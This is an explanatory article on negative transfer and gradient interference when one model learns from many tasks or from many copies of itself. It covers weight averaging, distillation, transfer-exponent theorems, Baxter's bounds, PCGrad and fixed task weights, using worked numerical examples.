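# Negative Transfer and Interference When One Model Learns from Many Different Tasks

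## The claim that many copies can learn as one

In machine learning, negative transfer occurs when a model ends up worse at one task because it also learned from other tasks. This has become a practical problem with large language models, the programs behind chatbots and coding agents. Such a model consists of a network design and a very long list of numbers, its weights, which determine how it responds to any input. Because the weights are stored in a file, a company can load them onto ten thousand machines and run ten thousand copies of the model, a collective in which each copy does different work. Suppose one copy gets better at writing software and another at drafting contracts. The company will want both improvements in a single new file, the shared model. Measurement can partly establish how much of each improvement the shared model keeps, and much forecasting about AI depends on the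 answer.

The best-known proponent of this claim is Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on deep learning. In May 2023, in an interview for the BBC's *AI 'godfather' Geoffrey Hinton warns of dangers as he quits Google*, he compared the copies of a chatbot to 10,000 people who all know a thing as soon as one of them learns it. Later that year, in the lecture abstract *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?*, Hinton (2023) explained that thousands of identical agents can study different datasets and share what they learn by "averaging their weight changes". Brains, and other learners that depend on the quirks of their own hardware, cannot share knowledge this way. One has to mimic the outputs of another, which Hinton called slow and painful. He still held this view in June 2025, when he said in the University of Bristol's *Richard Gregory Memorial Lecture*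 that digital systems are millions of times better than people at sharing information.

Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on the Dwarkesh Podcast, applied the same idea to future companies in *What fully automated firms will look like* (January 2025). He described a central model that keeps sending out specialised copies and reabsorbing what they have learned. Patel was only 25% sure that this roughly describes how such firms will work. He did not expect plain averaging to be enough, and imagined also using explicit summaries, shared internal representations and direct edits to the weights. He expected the copies to stay specialised, because complex skills seem to take many weights while facts take few. If so, the central model would have to be very large to hold every copy's skills, or it would have to give something up.

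In a later piece, *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner* (AGI is artificial general intelligence), Patel (2025) argued that one AI could in effect learn every job in the world by combining what its copies learn, but only once models can learn on the job, an ability researchers call continual learning. He gave even odds that models would learn on the job as well as humans do by 2032.

Soltoggio, Ben-Iwhiwhu and colleagues (2024), in *A collective AI via lifelong learning and sharing at the edge*, describe a similar vision, but their agents have no central model. Each agent keeps its own weights, learns over its lifetime, and requests or sends specific knowledge. Hinton's summary doesn't address what agents should exchange or how an agent can take in new knowledge without forgetting the old. Soltoggio and colleagues treat both as open questions. They also note that none of the standard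 methods for reusing knowledge would help if all the tasks were uncorrelated.

### How a copy learns, and what averaging does

A language model reads text in fragments called tokens and gives a probability to every possible next token. To train it, developers need a loss, a number that is high when the model does badly. For next-token prediction the usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct token. The gradient of the loss is the direction in weight space in which the loss rises fastest, and training takes a small step the other way:

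$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta - \eta\,\nabla L(\theta)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for all the weights, $L$ for the loss on a batch of examples, and $\eta$ for the step size. A training run repeats this update many thousands of times.

Now let $n$ copies start from the same weights, and let copy $i$ compute the gradient of the loss on its own work, $L_i$. If the batches are the same size, then

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\nabla L_i(\theta) \;=\; \nabla\!\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L_i(\theta)\right)$$

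The averaged step is exactly the step that one model would have computed from all the data. Developers rely on this whenever they split a training run across many chips, so Hinton is right about the mechanism.

The equation has two limits. First, it holds only while every copy has the same weights when it computes its gradient. After copies train separately for a week, their weights differ, and the average of their changes is in general no longer a step down the average loss. Second, even when the copies keep the same weights, the right-hand side contains the *average* loss, and a step that lowers the average can raise the loss on law while lowering the loss on coding.

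The closest established practice is federated learning, in which many devices compute updates on their own data and a central server combines them. Its standard form has many agents and a single task, according to Soltoggio and colleagues' comparison of research fields. Researchers have more recently begun to study the harder case where data differ from place to place and over time, and where forgetting becomes a problem. A collective whose copies do different jobs falls into this harder case.

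Steinhardt (2023), in *What will GPT-2030 look like?*, credited the claim to Hinton and estimated that a model of 2030 could learn from about a million copies at human speed. A million days is about 2,700 years, which he rounded to 2,500 human-equivalent years of learning per day. He derived the million in two ways, from the computing power that a developer would still own after training the model and from the likely number of users. He assumed that so much parallel learning wastes little, arguing that batches in the millions are routine and that research on the "gradient noise scale", a measure of how widely the gradients of different samples scatter around their mean, predicts little loss of efficiency below a critical batch size.

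This argument is reasonable for the average loss. It treats the disagreement between samples as noise, which more samples average away. But when one copy works on contracts and another on refund requests, some of the disagreement between their gradients comes from a lasting difference between the two jobs, and a million more copies would not remove it. The figure of 2,500 years estimates the total experience, but doesn't show how much of it becomes skill at each job.

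The form of the experience matters too. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers supply prompts with example answers and train the model to imitate them. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model makes its own attempts, a reward scores them (for example, by whether a program passes its tests), and training makes the high-scoring attempts more probable. Researchers call data on-policy when the model being trained produced the text or actions itself. RL data are normally on-policy, but SFT data usually are not, since people or other models wrote the answers. The distinction is less clear for a collective, because what the coding copy wrote last week was on-policy for that copy but not for a shared model with different weights.

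### Routes from many copies to one model

The simplest way to pool what the copies learn is joint training. Developers collect records from all the copies and train the shared model on the mixture, so that each training step averages over the tasks. This requires having all the data in one place at the same time. Sequential training covers one task after another, which suits data that arrives over months, but later training can erase earlier skills (catastrophic forgetting).

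Weight merging skips the shared training run. Each copy first trains alone on one domain and becomes a specialist. The developer then subtracts the starting weights $\theta_0$ from the specialist's weights $\theta_i$, which leaves a task vector, and adds a scaled sum of the task vectors back to the start:

$$\tau_i = \theta_i - \theta_0, \qquad \theta_{\text{merged}} = \theta_0 + \lambda\sum_{i=1}^{n}\tau_i$$

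With $\lambda = 1/n$ this is Hinton's averaging of weight changes, done once after the copies have trained separately for a long time instead of at every step. So the phrase covers both the exact procedure used inside a training run and an approximation that may or may not work, and optimists tend to treat the approximation as if it were as well established as the exact procedure.

Distillation passes on behaviour and leaves the specialist's weights alone. A student model trains to match the output probabilities of a teacher, usually by reducing the KL divergence between them. If $p$ is the teacher's distribution over next tokens and $q$ the student's, this is

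$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_x p(x)\log\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}$$

Distillation trains one model to mimic another's outputs, with a penalty that is zero when the two agree and grows as they move apart. By December 2025, Patel was leaning towards this approach. In the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (2025), he passed on Beren Millidge's suggestion that agents might do jobs and bring what they learned back to a "hive mind model" that distils from all of them in batches. He thought human-level continual learning might take another 5 to 10 years. Distillation still relies on mimicking outputs, however, which Hinton counted as the handicap of brains.

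Developers can also keep the lessons separate by freezing the main weights and storing each lesson in its own module, such as a small set of extra weights that only the coding work uses. Soltoggio and colleagues describe several such systems, including one in which agents request masks from each other. A mask is a pattern that picks out the part of a common network that serves a given task. With separate modules, lessons don't overwrite each other, but the system needs a way to pick the right module, and a lesson in one module doesn't help the others unless the design lets modules combine.

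### Choosing a baseline

Transfer is the effect, good or bad, that training on one task has on performance at another. Negative transfer is an outcome in which a model performs worse on a task than a stated baseline because its training included other tasks' data or updates. Interference is the process inside the model by which an update for one task disrupts another. Interference can occur without negative transfer, because a task can lose some performance to interference from one task and gain more from training on another.

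The most important words here are "against some stated baseline". In an invented example, three copies start from the same weights and train separately on coding, law and customer service records. A fourth run trains one model of the same size on all three sets of records. Test scores are out of 100.

| Task | Starting model | Specialist | Pooled model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 40 | 70 | 61 |
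| Law | 50 | 80 | 62 |
| Customer service | 60 | 80 | 75 |

Against the starting model, pooling is a success on every task, with gains of 21, 12 and 15 points. Against the specialists it falls short on every task, by 9, 18 and 5. Neither reading is wrong. A company that can run only one model should be pleased with the pooled one, and a company that can run three and send each request to the right one should keep the specialists. (The three specialists together have three times as many weights as the pooled model, so a comparison at equal size per model is generous to their side.)

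Neither comparison shows how much the other tasks hurt performance in law. Measuring that requires looking at the training compute. Suppose each specialist trained on 3,000 batches, and the pooled model trained on 1,000 from each of the three tasks. The totals match, but the pooled model had only a third of the specialist's practice in law. A second law specialist, trained on only 1,000 batches of law, would separate the effect of less practice from the effect of the other tasks. If it scores 60, the pooled model's 62 is slightly better, so the 18-point gap comes from less practice, and coding and customer service helped a little. If it scores 75, the other tasks lowered the law score by 13 points, and the case for negative transfer is strong. The table would be the same in both cases, so a paper that reports only its three columns has not settled whether interference took place.

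For comparing methods, one summary number is useful. The recovery rate is the share of the specialists' average gain over the starting model that the combined model keeps. With $B_i$, $S_i$ and $P_i$ for the scores of the starting model, the specialist and the pooled model on task $i$,

$$\text{recovery rate}=\frac{\sum_i (P_i-B_i)}{\sum_i (S_i-B_i)}=\frac{21+12+15}{30+30+20}=60\%$$

The shares by task are 70% for coding, 40% for law and 75% for customer service, so the average obscures how badly law did. The rate exceeds 100% if the combined model beats the specialists on average. It means little when the specialists barely improved, because the denominator is close to zero.

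Sequential training needs a measure that follows the scores over time. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato (2017), in *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning*, introduced backward transfer, the influence of learning a task on performance at earlier ones. If $R_{j,i}$ is the score on task $i$ after training on task $j$, and there are $T$ tasks, then

$$\text{BWT}=\frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{i=1}^{T-1}\left(R_{T,i}-R_{i,i}\right)$$

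Suppose the pooled model in the table had learned coding first, then law, then customer service. Its coding score fell from 70 right after the coding stage to 61 at the end, and its law score fell from 77 to 62. Backward transfer is the average of these changes, −9 and −15, which is −12. A negative value means forgetting. Customer service came last and isn't included in the average, so the measure doesn't reflect that the model reached only 75 there, against the specialist's 80. A model that learns nothing at any stage scores zero, the same as one that learns every task and forgets nothing, so backward transfer is of little use without the final scores.

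*Buffer-based Gradient Projection for Continual Federated Learning* (2024) applies the formula to a global model that learns from many clients, which is close to the collective's situation. *Brain-Inspired Hierarchical Modularity for General Continual Learning* (2026) reverses the formula's sign, so that lower is better, and adds a second measure of forgetting based on how far a task's score has fallen from its best.

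Forward transfer, the effect of earlier tasks on later ones, is measured less uniformly. *Brain-Inspired Hierarchical Modularity for General Continual Learning* defines it as the model's score on a task before training on that task, minus the score of an untrained or reference model. *Continual Deep Learning by Functional Regularisation of Memorable Past* (2020) instead compares the model's score after training with that of an independent model that learned only that task. By this stricter standard, its method, FROMP, gained 6.1 percentage points on Split CIFAR, an image-recognition benchmark divided into successive tasks. An older method, EWC, gained 0.17, well within its margin of error. So a model that learns tasks in sequence can outperform a model trained on only one task. But the single-task model in that test had no earlier training, whereas a copy of a large language model specialising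 in law has already been trained on a large amount of text.

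## How much data from other tasks is worth

In the invented example above, two thirds of the pooled model's training was on coding and customer service. How far that training can replace training on law is partly a statistical question, and some of the limits apply to every network and training method.

### When two jobs need different answers

A single model cannot always answer correctly in two tasks if they require different answers to the same input. Suppose one copy of a model answers refund requests for a shop that accepts returns after 30 days, and another copy answers them for a shop that doesn't. Both receive only the message "I bought this five weeks ago and want my money back". The right answer is yes for the first shop and no for the second. A model that sees only the message must say yes equally often for both shops, so its error rates on this message for the two shops add up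 to 100%.

More data doesn't help. If half the training records come from each shop, the lowest possible loss is ln 2, or about 0.69, per message, which the model reaches by giving each answer a probability of one half. If 90% of the records come from the lenient shop, the best probability for "yes" is 0.9, and a model that picks the more likely answer is always wrong at the strict shop.

Adding information about the job to the prompt removes the conflict. If the prompt includes the shop's returns policy, the two inputs differ, and one set of weights can in principle learn both lessons. Some systems instead use separate weights for each job. But adding the information is possible only if the records contain it. When a copy has learned a client's preferences from weeks of feedback, those preferences may not be written down anywhere in its records.

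### An exchange rate between tasks

An example from one task may be of little use for another, even when the same rule works best for both. Hanneke and Kpotufe (2020) studied this favourable case in *A No-Free-Lunch Theorem for MultiTask Learning*. Their learner picks a classifier, a rule that gives each input one of two labels, from a fixed class. They assumed that the same classifier is the best in the class for every task, so the tasks cannot conflict over which classifier to learn.

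A classifier's excess error on a task is its error rate minus the error rate of the best classifier. Write $\mathcal{E}_P(h)$ for the excess error of classifier $h$ on a source task $P$, and $\mathcal{E}_D(h)$ for its excess error on the target task $D$. The source has transfer exponent $\rho$ to the target if, for every $h$ in the class and some constant $C$,

$$\mathcal{E}_D(h) \le C\,\mathcal{E}_P(h)^{1/\rho}$$

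So a classifier with very low excess error on the source also has fairly low excess error on the target, but the guarantee weakens as $\rho$ grows. Ignoring the constant, an excess error of 0.01 on the source guarantees an excess error on the target of at most 0.01 if $\rho = 1$, 0.1 if $\rho = 2$, and 0.22 if $\rho = 3$.

With noise-free labels, $n$ examples from a task reduce the excess error on that task to about $1/n$. If the $n$ examples come from the source task instead, they reduce the target's excess error to about $(1/n)^{1/\rho}$, the same as $n^{1/\rho}$ target examples would. At $\rho = 2$, 10,000 source examples are worth about 100 target examples, and at $\rho = 3$ about 22. The same conversion holds for noisy labels. The exponent can also be below 1, in which case source examples are worth more than target examples.

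The loss can come simply from where the examples lie. Suppose a learner must find the contract value above which a company requires a second signature. In the target job, contract values spread evenly around the cut-off, while in the source job they thin out just above it. If the learner places the cut-off slightly too high, by $\tau$, its errors on the target grow in proportion to $\tau$, but its errors on the source grow only in proportion to $\tau^\rho$, so the mistake barely shows in the source data. If the two jobs swap roles, the exponent is 1, because the learner then has data from the job with plenty of contracts near the cut-off. Hanneke and Kpotufe conclude that no symmetric measure of distance between two tasks can capture how much each helps the other.

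### The best achievable error

Now take $N$ source tasks plus the target, and rank all of them by their exponents, so that $\rho_{(1)} \le \rho_{(2)} \le \dots$ and $n_{(s)}$ is the number of examples from the task in place $s$. For exponents of at least 1, Hanneke and Kpotufe proved that

$$\inf_{\hat h}\,\sup_{\Pi}\;\mathbb{E}\big[\mathcal{E}_D(\hat h)\big] \;\asymp\; \min_{1\le t\le N+1}\Big(\sum_{s=1}^{t} n_{(s)}\Big)^{-1/\left((2-\beta)\,\bar\rho_t\right)}$$

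The left side is the minimax error, which is the expected excess error of the best possible learning method $\hat h$ on the worst collection of tasks $\Pi$ with the given exponents, sample sizes and noise level. The sign $\asymp$ means equality up to constants and logarithmic factors. On the right, $t$ is the number of closest tasks that the learner pools, chosen to minimize the expression, and $\bar\rho_t$ is the average exponent of those tasks, weighted by sample size.

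The parameter $\beta$ runs from 0 to 1 and describes label noise. A classifier with excess error $\varepsilon$ disagrees with the best classifier on a fraction of the inputs that is at most a constant times $\varepsilon^\beta$. When $\beta = 1$, the labels are reliable enough for the excess error to fall like $1/m$ as the number of examples $m$ grows. When $\beta = 0$, the labels may be arbitrarily close to coin flips, and the excess error falls only like $1/\sqrt{m}$.

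As an example, let $\beta = 0$ and let every task supply 100 examples.

| Tasks in the pool | Examples | Average $\rho$ | Term in the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| The target alone | 100 | 1 | 0.10 |
| Ten close tasks ($\rho = 1$), target included | 1,000 | 1 | 0.03 |
| Those ten plus 90 distant tasks ($\rho = 3$) | 10,000 | 2.8 | 0.19 |

These bounds omit constants, so the comparison between rows means more than the values. The largest pool has a hundred times as much data as the target alone, but its bound is worse. The formula takes the minimum over the rows, so the best achievable error stays at about 0.03. A learner that knows which tasks are close can stop after ten, so the other 90 don't increase its error.

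The figure of 0.19 is too pessimistic even for a learner that ignores the ranking. Plain pooling treats all examples as if they came from one task and picks the classifier with the fewest mistakes. *When More Data Doesn't Help* (Hanneke and Xu, 2026) restates a sharper bound for this procedure from the earlier work, and that bound gives about 0.1 here. Among 10,000 very noisy labels, chance alone shifts the count of mistakes by about 100. A classifier with an excess error of 0.1 on the target makes about 100 extra mistakes on the 1,000 close examples and possibly almost none on the rest, so chance can hide the difference. By this bound, the 9,900 additional examples do not improve the result on the target.

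Pooling can also cause negative transfer, even between tasks that share the same best classifier. Hanneke and Kpotufe constructed a source and a target of this kind for which pooling harms performance on the target once there are enough source examples. At $\beta = 0$ with 100 target examples, 80,000 source examples are enough. The pooled classifier then has an expected excess error of at least 0.25 on the target, compared with about 0.1 (again without constants) from training on the 100 target examples alone. The pooled classifier does well on the source, so a developer who looked only at the average over all 80,100 examples would not notice the problem.

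### Why the data may not reveal which sources to use

The formula assumes that the learner is given the ranking of the tasks. Hanneke and Kpotufe proved that, in general, an algorithm cannot work out this ranking from the data. For any algorithm that is given only the datasets, and any $\beta$ below 1, there is a collection of tasks, all with the same best classifier, on which the algorithm's excess error is at least a constant times $n_D^{-1/(2-\beta)}$, where $n_D$ is the number of target examples. This is the rate the target's own data would give, and the bound holds however many other tasks there are. On the same tasks, an algorithm that is also given the ranking can achieve arbitrarily low error with enough sources.

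The proof uses only two possible inputs, A and B. A has the same label in every task, so the learner only has to find the right label for B. Benign sources contain only B, always with the right label. In noisy sources, B appears only some of the time, and its label is correct only slightly more than half the time. Each source supplies a few examples.

An example with invented numbers shows why this is hard. Suppose there are 20 benign sources and 40,000 noisy ones, each with three examples, and for simplicity the noisy sources contain only B, with coin-flip labels. Each benign dataset has three identical, correct labels. But about 10,000 of the noisy datasets also have three identical labels, and roughly half of those are wrong. Among those 10,000, the number right and the number wrong typically differ by about 100 in either direction, and the benign sources add only 20 to the right side.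 That is too few to detect from the data, although someone who knew which sources were benign would need to look at only one of them.

Collecting more data from each task might help, since 50 identical labels in a row would hardly occur by chance. The original proof applies only when each source has fewer than $2/\beta - 1$ examples, which at $\beta = 1/2$ allows only two. Hanneke and Kpotufe left open whether larger datasets would let an algorithm compare and rank the tasks.

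Hanneke and Xu showed that larger datasets don't solve the problem either. Their construction has only fair sources, which have the same distribution as the target and label B slightly better than chance, and noisy sources, which beat chance by even less. For any number of examples $n$ per task, there is a number of tasks $N$ large enough that every algorithm without outside information misses the minimax rate, with excess error at least of order $(n\sqrt{N})^{-1/(2-\beta)}$. Plain pooling achieves this rate up to a logarithmic factor. The failure is milder than in the earlier theorem because adding tasks can still reduce the error, though by less than it would for a learner who knew which tasks to use.

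The theorem also requires at least $n^{n\beta/(1-\beta)}$ tasks. At $\beta = 1/2$ and $n = 100$ examples per task, that is $100^{100}$, or $10^{200}$. Even if each of the million copies in Steinhardt's estimate had a different job, the condition at $\beta = 1/2$ would hold only if each copy brought back at most seven examples ($7^7$ is about 820,000 and $8^8$ nearly 17 million). Hanneke and Xu concede that so many tasks are hardly realistic. All the known impossibility results require the number of tasks to grow at least exponentially with $n$, while plain pooling is nearly optimal when the number grows no faster than a power of $\log n$. Many realistic collectives probably lie between these two ranges, where nobody has proved either result.

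### When pooling works

Hanneke and Kpotufe showed that plain pooling is close to optimal for every target when $\beta = 1$. In the example with 100 tasks, the ten close tasks would then give a bound of about 0.001, and adding the 90 distant ones would change it only by a logarithmic factor. A distant task still contributes few examples that matter for the target, but those few are reliable, and the other examples don't add enough noise to obscure them. If the result carries over to language models, pooling should be safer for work with a dependable check, such as code with a good test suite, than for work that customers rate erratically. The result still assumes that the tasks share a best classifier.

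Pooling also works if a fixed share of all the examples comes from close tasks. The bound then depends on a quantile of the transfer exponents, such as the median, so examples from distant tasks do limited harm even if they are a large minority.

Some algorithms can do better than plain pooling without knowing how the sources rank. In one of Hanneke and Xu's examples, a single source has clearly informative labels and all the others have coin flips for labels. When there are many coin-flip sources, plain pooling's error no longer shrinks as the datasets grow. Their alternative goes through the datasets one at a time, discards the classifiers that each dataset rules out, and returns one of those left at the end. A coin-flip dataset rules out almost nothing, so it does little harm, and the error falls to order $1/n$. The impossibility theorems therefore exclude only an algorithm that succeeds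 in all cases, and leave room for algorithms that pick good sources in many ordinary cases.

### Sharing features instead of answers

Older theory is more encouraging. Baxter (2011), in *A Model of Inductive Bias Learning* (first published in 2000), assumed that tasks share useful features, but not that one classifier is best for all of them. In his neural-network version, the lower layers compute features for all tasks, and each task has its own output unit. The learner knows which task each example belongs to, so the same input can have opposite answers in two tasks without conflict.

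With $N$ tasks, the number of examples that each task needs is of order

$$a + \frac{b}{N}$$

Here $a$ is the number of examples needed to learn a task once the right features are known, and $b$ measures the complexity of the possible feature sets. If $a = 100$ and $b = 10{,}000$, a task on its own needs about 10,100 examples. Each task needs 1,100 examples when there are ten tasks and 200 when there are a hundred, but never fewer than 100. Baxter proved a lower bound of the same form for features with yes-or-no values, so the saving and the minimum are both real. Depending on the features, the reduction in examples needed per task ranges from none to a factor of $N$.

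*The Benefit of Multitask Representation Learning* (Maurer, Pontil and Romera-Paredes, 2015) shows when learning a common representation beats learning each task separately. For classifiers that divide the inputs with a flat boundary, this depends on the number of examples per task, the number of tasks and the intrinsic dimension of the data. Baxter's formula suggests that the number of examples matters because a task with far more than $a + b$ of its own has little to gain from shared features.

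These results don't contradict the impossibility theorems, because they guarantee less than the theorems rule out. Baxter's guarantee covers the average error over the tasks, and an average of 0.02 over 100 tasks could include two tasks on which the model is always wrong. His framework also covers new tasks of the same kind, but it only limits how often high errors occur. If the bound on the average error is 0.02, at most a fifth of new tasks can have an error of 0.1 or more with the best classifier that the learned features allow. Hanneke and Kpotufe asked for low error on one particular target while its own data stay fixed and only the number of other tasks grows. Even in Baxter's formula, each task has to supply its own $a$ examples.

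### What a developer knows that the algorithm does not

A developer who pools records from many copies knows which client, job and tools each record came from, information that the learner in the impossibility theorems lacks. Ordinary knowledge of the jobs often lets the developer turn this information into a rough ranking of the tasks, though knowing that a record comes from tax work does not by itself reveal how much it helps with contract law. A rough ranking can be enough, because in Hanneke and Kpotufe's ranking-based method, mixing up the order of two tasks does no harm if both belong inside the best pool or both belong outside it. Hanneke and Xu conclude that designers of better multitask algorithms need such outside information about their sources.

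The developer can also test a source by training with and without it and comparing the results on held-out examples from the target job. This requires target data, and where target data are plentiful the impossibility theorem matters little anyway. With constants dropped, its limit at $\beta = 0$ is about 0.01 for a job with 10,000 examples of its own and about 0.3 for a job with ten. The danger is therefore greatest for rare jobs, which could gain the most from other jobs' data but have the fewest examples for checking whether it helps.

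The theorems also describe worst cases, and only experiments on real mixtures of tasks can show how common those are. None of these four papers analyses a large pretrained language model that keeps learning from its copies. Baxter's formula does suggest that if such a model already has most of the features its jobs require, earlier training has done most of the learning that $b$ measures, leaving less for the copies to share. Each job would still need its own $a$ examples, perhaps only a few, and pooling would mainly help with jobs that depend on features the pretrained model lacks.

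## Gradient conflict when tasks are trained together

Joint training moves the weights in small steps against the average of the tasks' gradients, and it can reduce performance more than the statistical limits make unavoidable.

### One step on a mixed batch

Suppose a model has a single weight $\theta$ and trains on two tasks at once, with the losses

$$L_1(\theta) = (\theta-1)^2, \qquad L_2(\theta) = (\theta+1)^2$$

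Suppose task 1's loss is lowest at $\theta = 1$ and task 2's is lowest at $\theta = -1$. The sum of the losses is lowest at $\theta = 0$, where each task has a loss of 1. The gradients there are −2 and 2, so they cancel and training stops, although training on either task alone would reduce its loss further.

Multiplying $L_2$ by 9 moves the best value for the sum to −0.8, where task 1 has a loss of 3.24 and task 2 a loss of 0.36 (or 0.04 in the old units). A developer could cause this shift without changing the task by switching its units from yards to feet, which multiplies every squared error by 9. The tasks conflict exactly as much as before, but task 2 now dominates because its gradient at any given $\theta$ is nine times as large.

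A developer can correct this by multiplying each task's loss by a fixed number, its task weight. With task weights $w$ and $1-w$ on the original losses, training ends at $\theta = 2w-1$, with losses of $4(1-w)^2$ and $4w^2$. Setting $w = 0.5$ restores the even split, but no value of $w$ brings both losses below 1. Researchers call a model Pareto optimal if no other setting of $\theta$ improves one task without making another worse, and they call the set of such outcomes the Pareto front. Changing the task weights only changes which point on the front training reaches.

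In a real network, the gradient has one entry for every weight in the model. Multiplying the matching entries of two gradients and adding up the results gives their inner product, $g_i \cdot g_j$. A small step of size $\eta$ against task $j$'s gradient changes task $i$'s loss by about

$$\Delta L_i \approx -\eta\, g_i \cdot g_j$$

Two tasks' gradients conflict when their inner product is negative, because a step that helps one task then raises the loss of the other. Papers often report the cosine similarity, which is the inner product of the gradients divided by the product of their lengths. It ranges from −1 for opposite directions to 1 for identical ones.

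### When conflict does harm

Conflicting gradients alone don't prevent progress on the average loss, since a small enough step along the averaged gradient still lowers it. Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning*, argued that the damage comes when three conditions coincide: the gradients conflict, one is much larger than the other, and the loss has high curvature, so the gradient changes quickly along the step. The step then helps the dominant task less, and harms the other task more, than an estimate from the gradient would suggest.

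The example with the factor of 9 has all three. At $\theta = 0$ the gradients are −2 and 18, which add up to 16, so a step of size 0.1 moves $\theta$ to −1.6. Going by the gradients alone, task 2's loss should fall by 28.8 and task 1's should rise by 3.2. In fact task 2's loss falls by only 5.76 and task 1's rises by the same amount, from 1 to 6.76, so the total stays at 10. A step half as large would have moved $\theta$ to −0.8, which minimizes the total. Smaller steps therefore prevent part of the harm, but task 1's loss still rises to 3.24 at that point.

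Yu and colleagues looked for these conditions in a neural network that learned two simulated robot tasks, reaching for a point and pressing a button from above. Curvature was high throughout the first 100 iterations. Until the network began to solve the second task, the gradients also differed greatly in size in most of the iterations where they conflicted.

### Editing the gradients

Their remedy, PCGrad (short for "projecting conflicting gradients"), leaves gradients alone when they agree. When two gradients conflict, it removes from each the part that points against the other:

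$$g_1' = g_1 - \frac{g_1\cdot g_2}{\lVert g_2\rVert^2}\,g_2, \qquad g_2' = g_2 - \frac{g_1\cdot g_2}{\lVert g_1\rVert^2}\,g_1$$

In a model with two weights, the task gradients $g_1 = (1, 0)$ and $g_2 = (-1, 1)$ conflict because their inner product is −1. Their sum is $(0, 1)$, which has an inner product of zero with $g_1$, so task 1 makes no progress. PCGrad changes $g_1$ to $(0.5, 0.5)$ and $g_2$ to $(0, 1)$. A step against the sum of these modified gradients, $(0.5, 1.5)$, lowers both losses.

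Other methods reach a similar result. GradNorm, a loss-balancing method from 2018, keeps the direction of each task's gradient and adjusts only its length, so that no task dominates just because its gradient is larger. MGDA (the multiple-gradient descent algorithm) takes the shortest weighted average of the gradients to find a direction that lowers every loss. The table shows a simplified version of each method applied to the same two gradients. Progress is the fall in a task's loss per unit of step size.

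| Method | Combined gradient | Progress, task 1 | Progress, task 2 | Same as task weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | (0, 1) | 0 | 1 | 1 and 1 |
| PCGrad | (0.5, 1.5) | 0.5 | 1 | 2 and 1.5 |
| Equal lengths, as in GradNorm | (0.29, 0.71) | 0.29 | 0.41 | 1 and 0.71 |
| MGDA | (0.2, 0.4) | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 and 0.4 |

PCGrad seems to help task 1 without reducing task 2's progress, but its combined gradient is 58% longer than the plain sum. If it were scaled down to the same length as the plain sum, task 2's progress would drop from 1 to about 0.63.

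None of these methods helps with the example with one weight. Anywhere between −1 and 1, the two gradients point in exactly opposite directions, so PCGrad removes both completely and training stops wherever it is. Yu and colleagues proved that, for two tasks with convex losses, PCGrad ends either at the minimum of the summed loss or at a point where the gradients are exactly opposed, as they are here. They considered the second outcome unlikely in practice because gradients from small batches are noisy. With more than two tasks, the result depends on the order of the projections, which PCGrad chooses at random. *Conflict-Averse Gradient Descent for Multi-task Learning* (2021), which proposes a rival method, suggests that the importance of this random order means removing the conflicting part may not always be right.

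In early tests on Meta-World, a benchmark of simulated robot-arm tasks, PCGrad learned all ten tasks in the smaller set and about 70% of the fifty in the larger one. An ordinary network trained on all the tasks failed to learn half of them in either set. Separate networks for each task eventually matched PCGrad but needed about 2 million more samples for the ten tasks and 15 million more for the fifty. A version of PCGrad that changed only the lengths of the gradients did about as well as GradNorm and much worse than the full method, so Yu and colleagues concluded that changing their direction was essential.

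### The case for fixed task weights

The last column of the table suggests a simpler explanation. Each update is a weighted sum of the original gradients, and the three special methods all weight task 1 between 1.3 and 1.5 times as heavily as task 2. In 2022, two groups tested whether ordinary training could do as well.

In *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning*, Kurin, De Palma and colleagues (2022) added up the task losses with equal weights and used standard precautions from single-task training, such as stopping early, randomly switching off parts of the network during training and penalising large weights. They tested this on three image benchmarks and both sets of Meta-World robot tasks, and no specialised multi-task method consistently beat the plain sum. On the robot tasks, where they also normalised the rewards and enlarged the store of past experience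 from which the network learns, PCGrad's advantage disappeared. They attributed the plain sum's weak result in Yu and colleagues' experiments to the lack of reward normalisation. A run on the set of fifty tasks took about 15 hours with the plain sum and more than a week with PCGrad or MGDA.

Kurin and colleagues also offer an explanation based on overfitting, in which a model learns its training examples too closely and does worse on new ones. On CelebA, a set of face photographs with 40 yes-or-no attributes to predict, training on the plain sum of the task losses without any precautions quickly brought every task's training loss close to its minimum, so conflict was not preventing the network from learning the tasks together. The network was overfitting, and the special methods reduced this partly by optimising less thoroughly.

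In *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?*, Xin, Ghorbani and colleagues at Google (2022) traced the whole trade-off curve between two tasks, translating English into French and into Chinese. They varied the share of French in each batch from 10% to 90% and tried six learning rates (base step sizes) for each of the nine mixtures, so they trained 54 models for one curve. They kept the network small to make the tasks interfere more, which should have favoured the multi-task optimization methods. Yet the results of PCGrad, GradNorm, MGDA and two other such methods all fell on the same curve as the fixed mixtures. In most runs, the task weights that these methods assigned hardly changed during training.

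The result was different for French and Romanian, where Romanian had only about 610,000 training examples and French had 41 million. On test data there was no trade-off between the two languages, because a fixed mixture of roughly 30 to 70 was best for both. The special methods stayed near equal weights and did clearly worse.

Xin and colleagues attribute many published gains to poor tuning. Testing only three widely spaced learning rates, as researchers often do, caused six to seven times as much variation in the results as changing the random seed. Published error rates for MGDA on CelebA range from 8.25% to 10.82%, a far wider spread than Xin and colleagues found between methods in their own tests.

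The two groups disagree about whether equal weights are good enough. On Cityscapes, a set of street scenes, a network has to label objects and estimate distances. The labelling loss is about ten times as large as the distance loss, similar to the factor of 9 above. Kurin and colleagues found equal weights good enough there, but most of Xin and colleagues' best models gave labelling a weight below 0.2. Kurin and colleagues also picked the best moment of training separately for each measure, so their result doesn't show that one model is good at both tasks. It is therefore safer for a collective that needs a single shared model to assume that weights matter.

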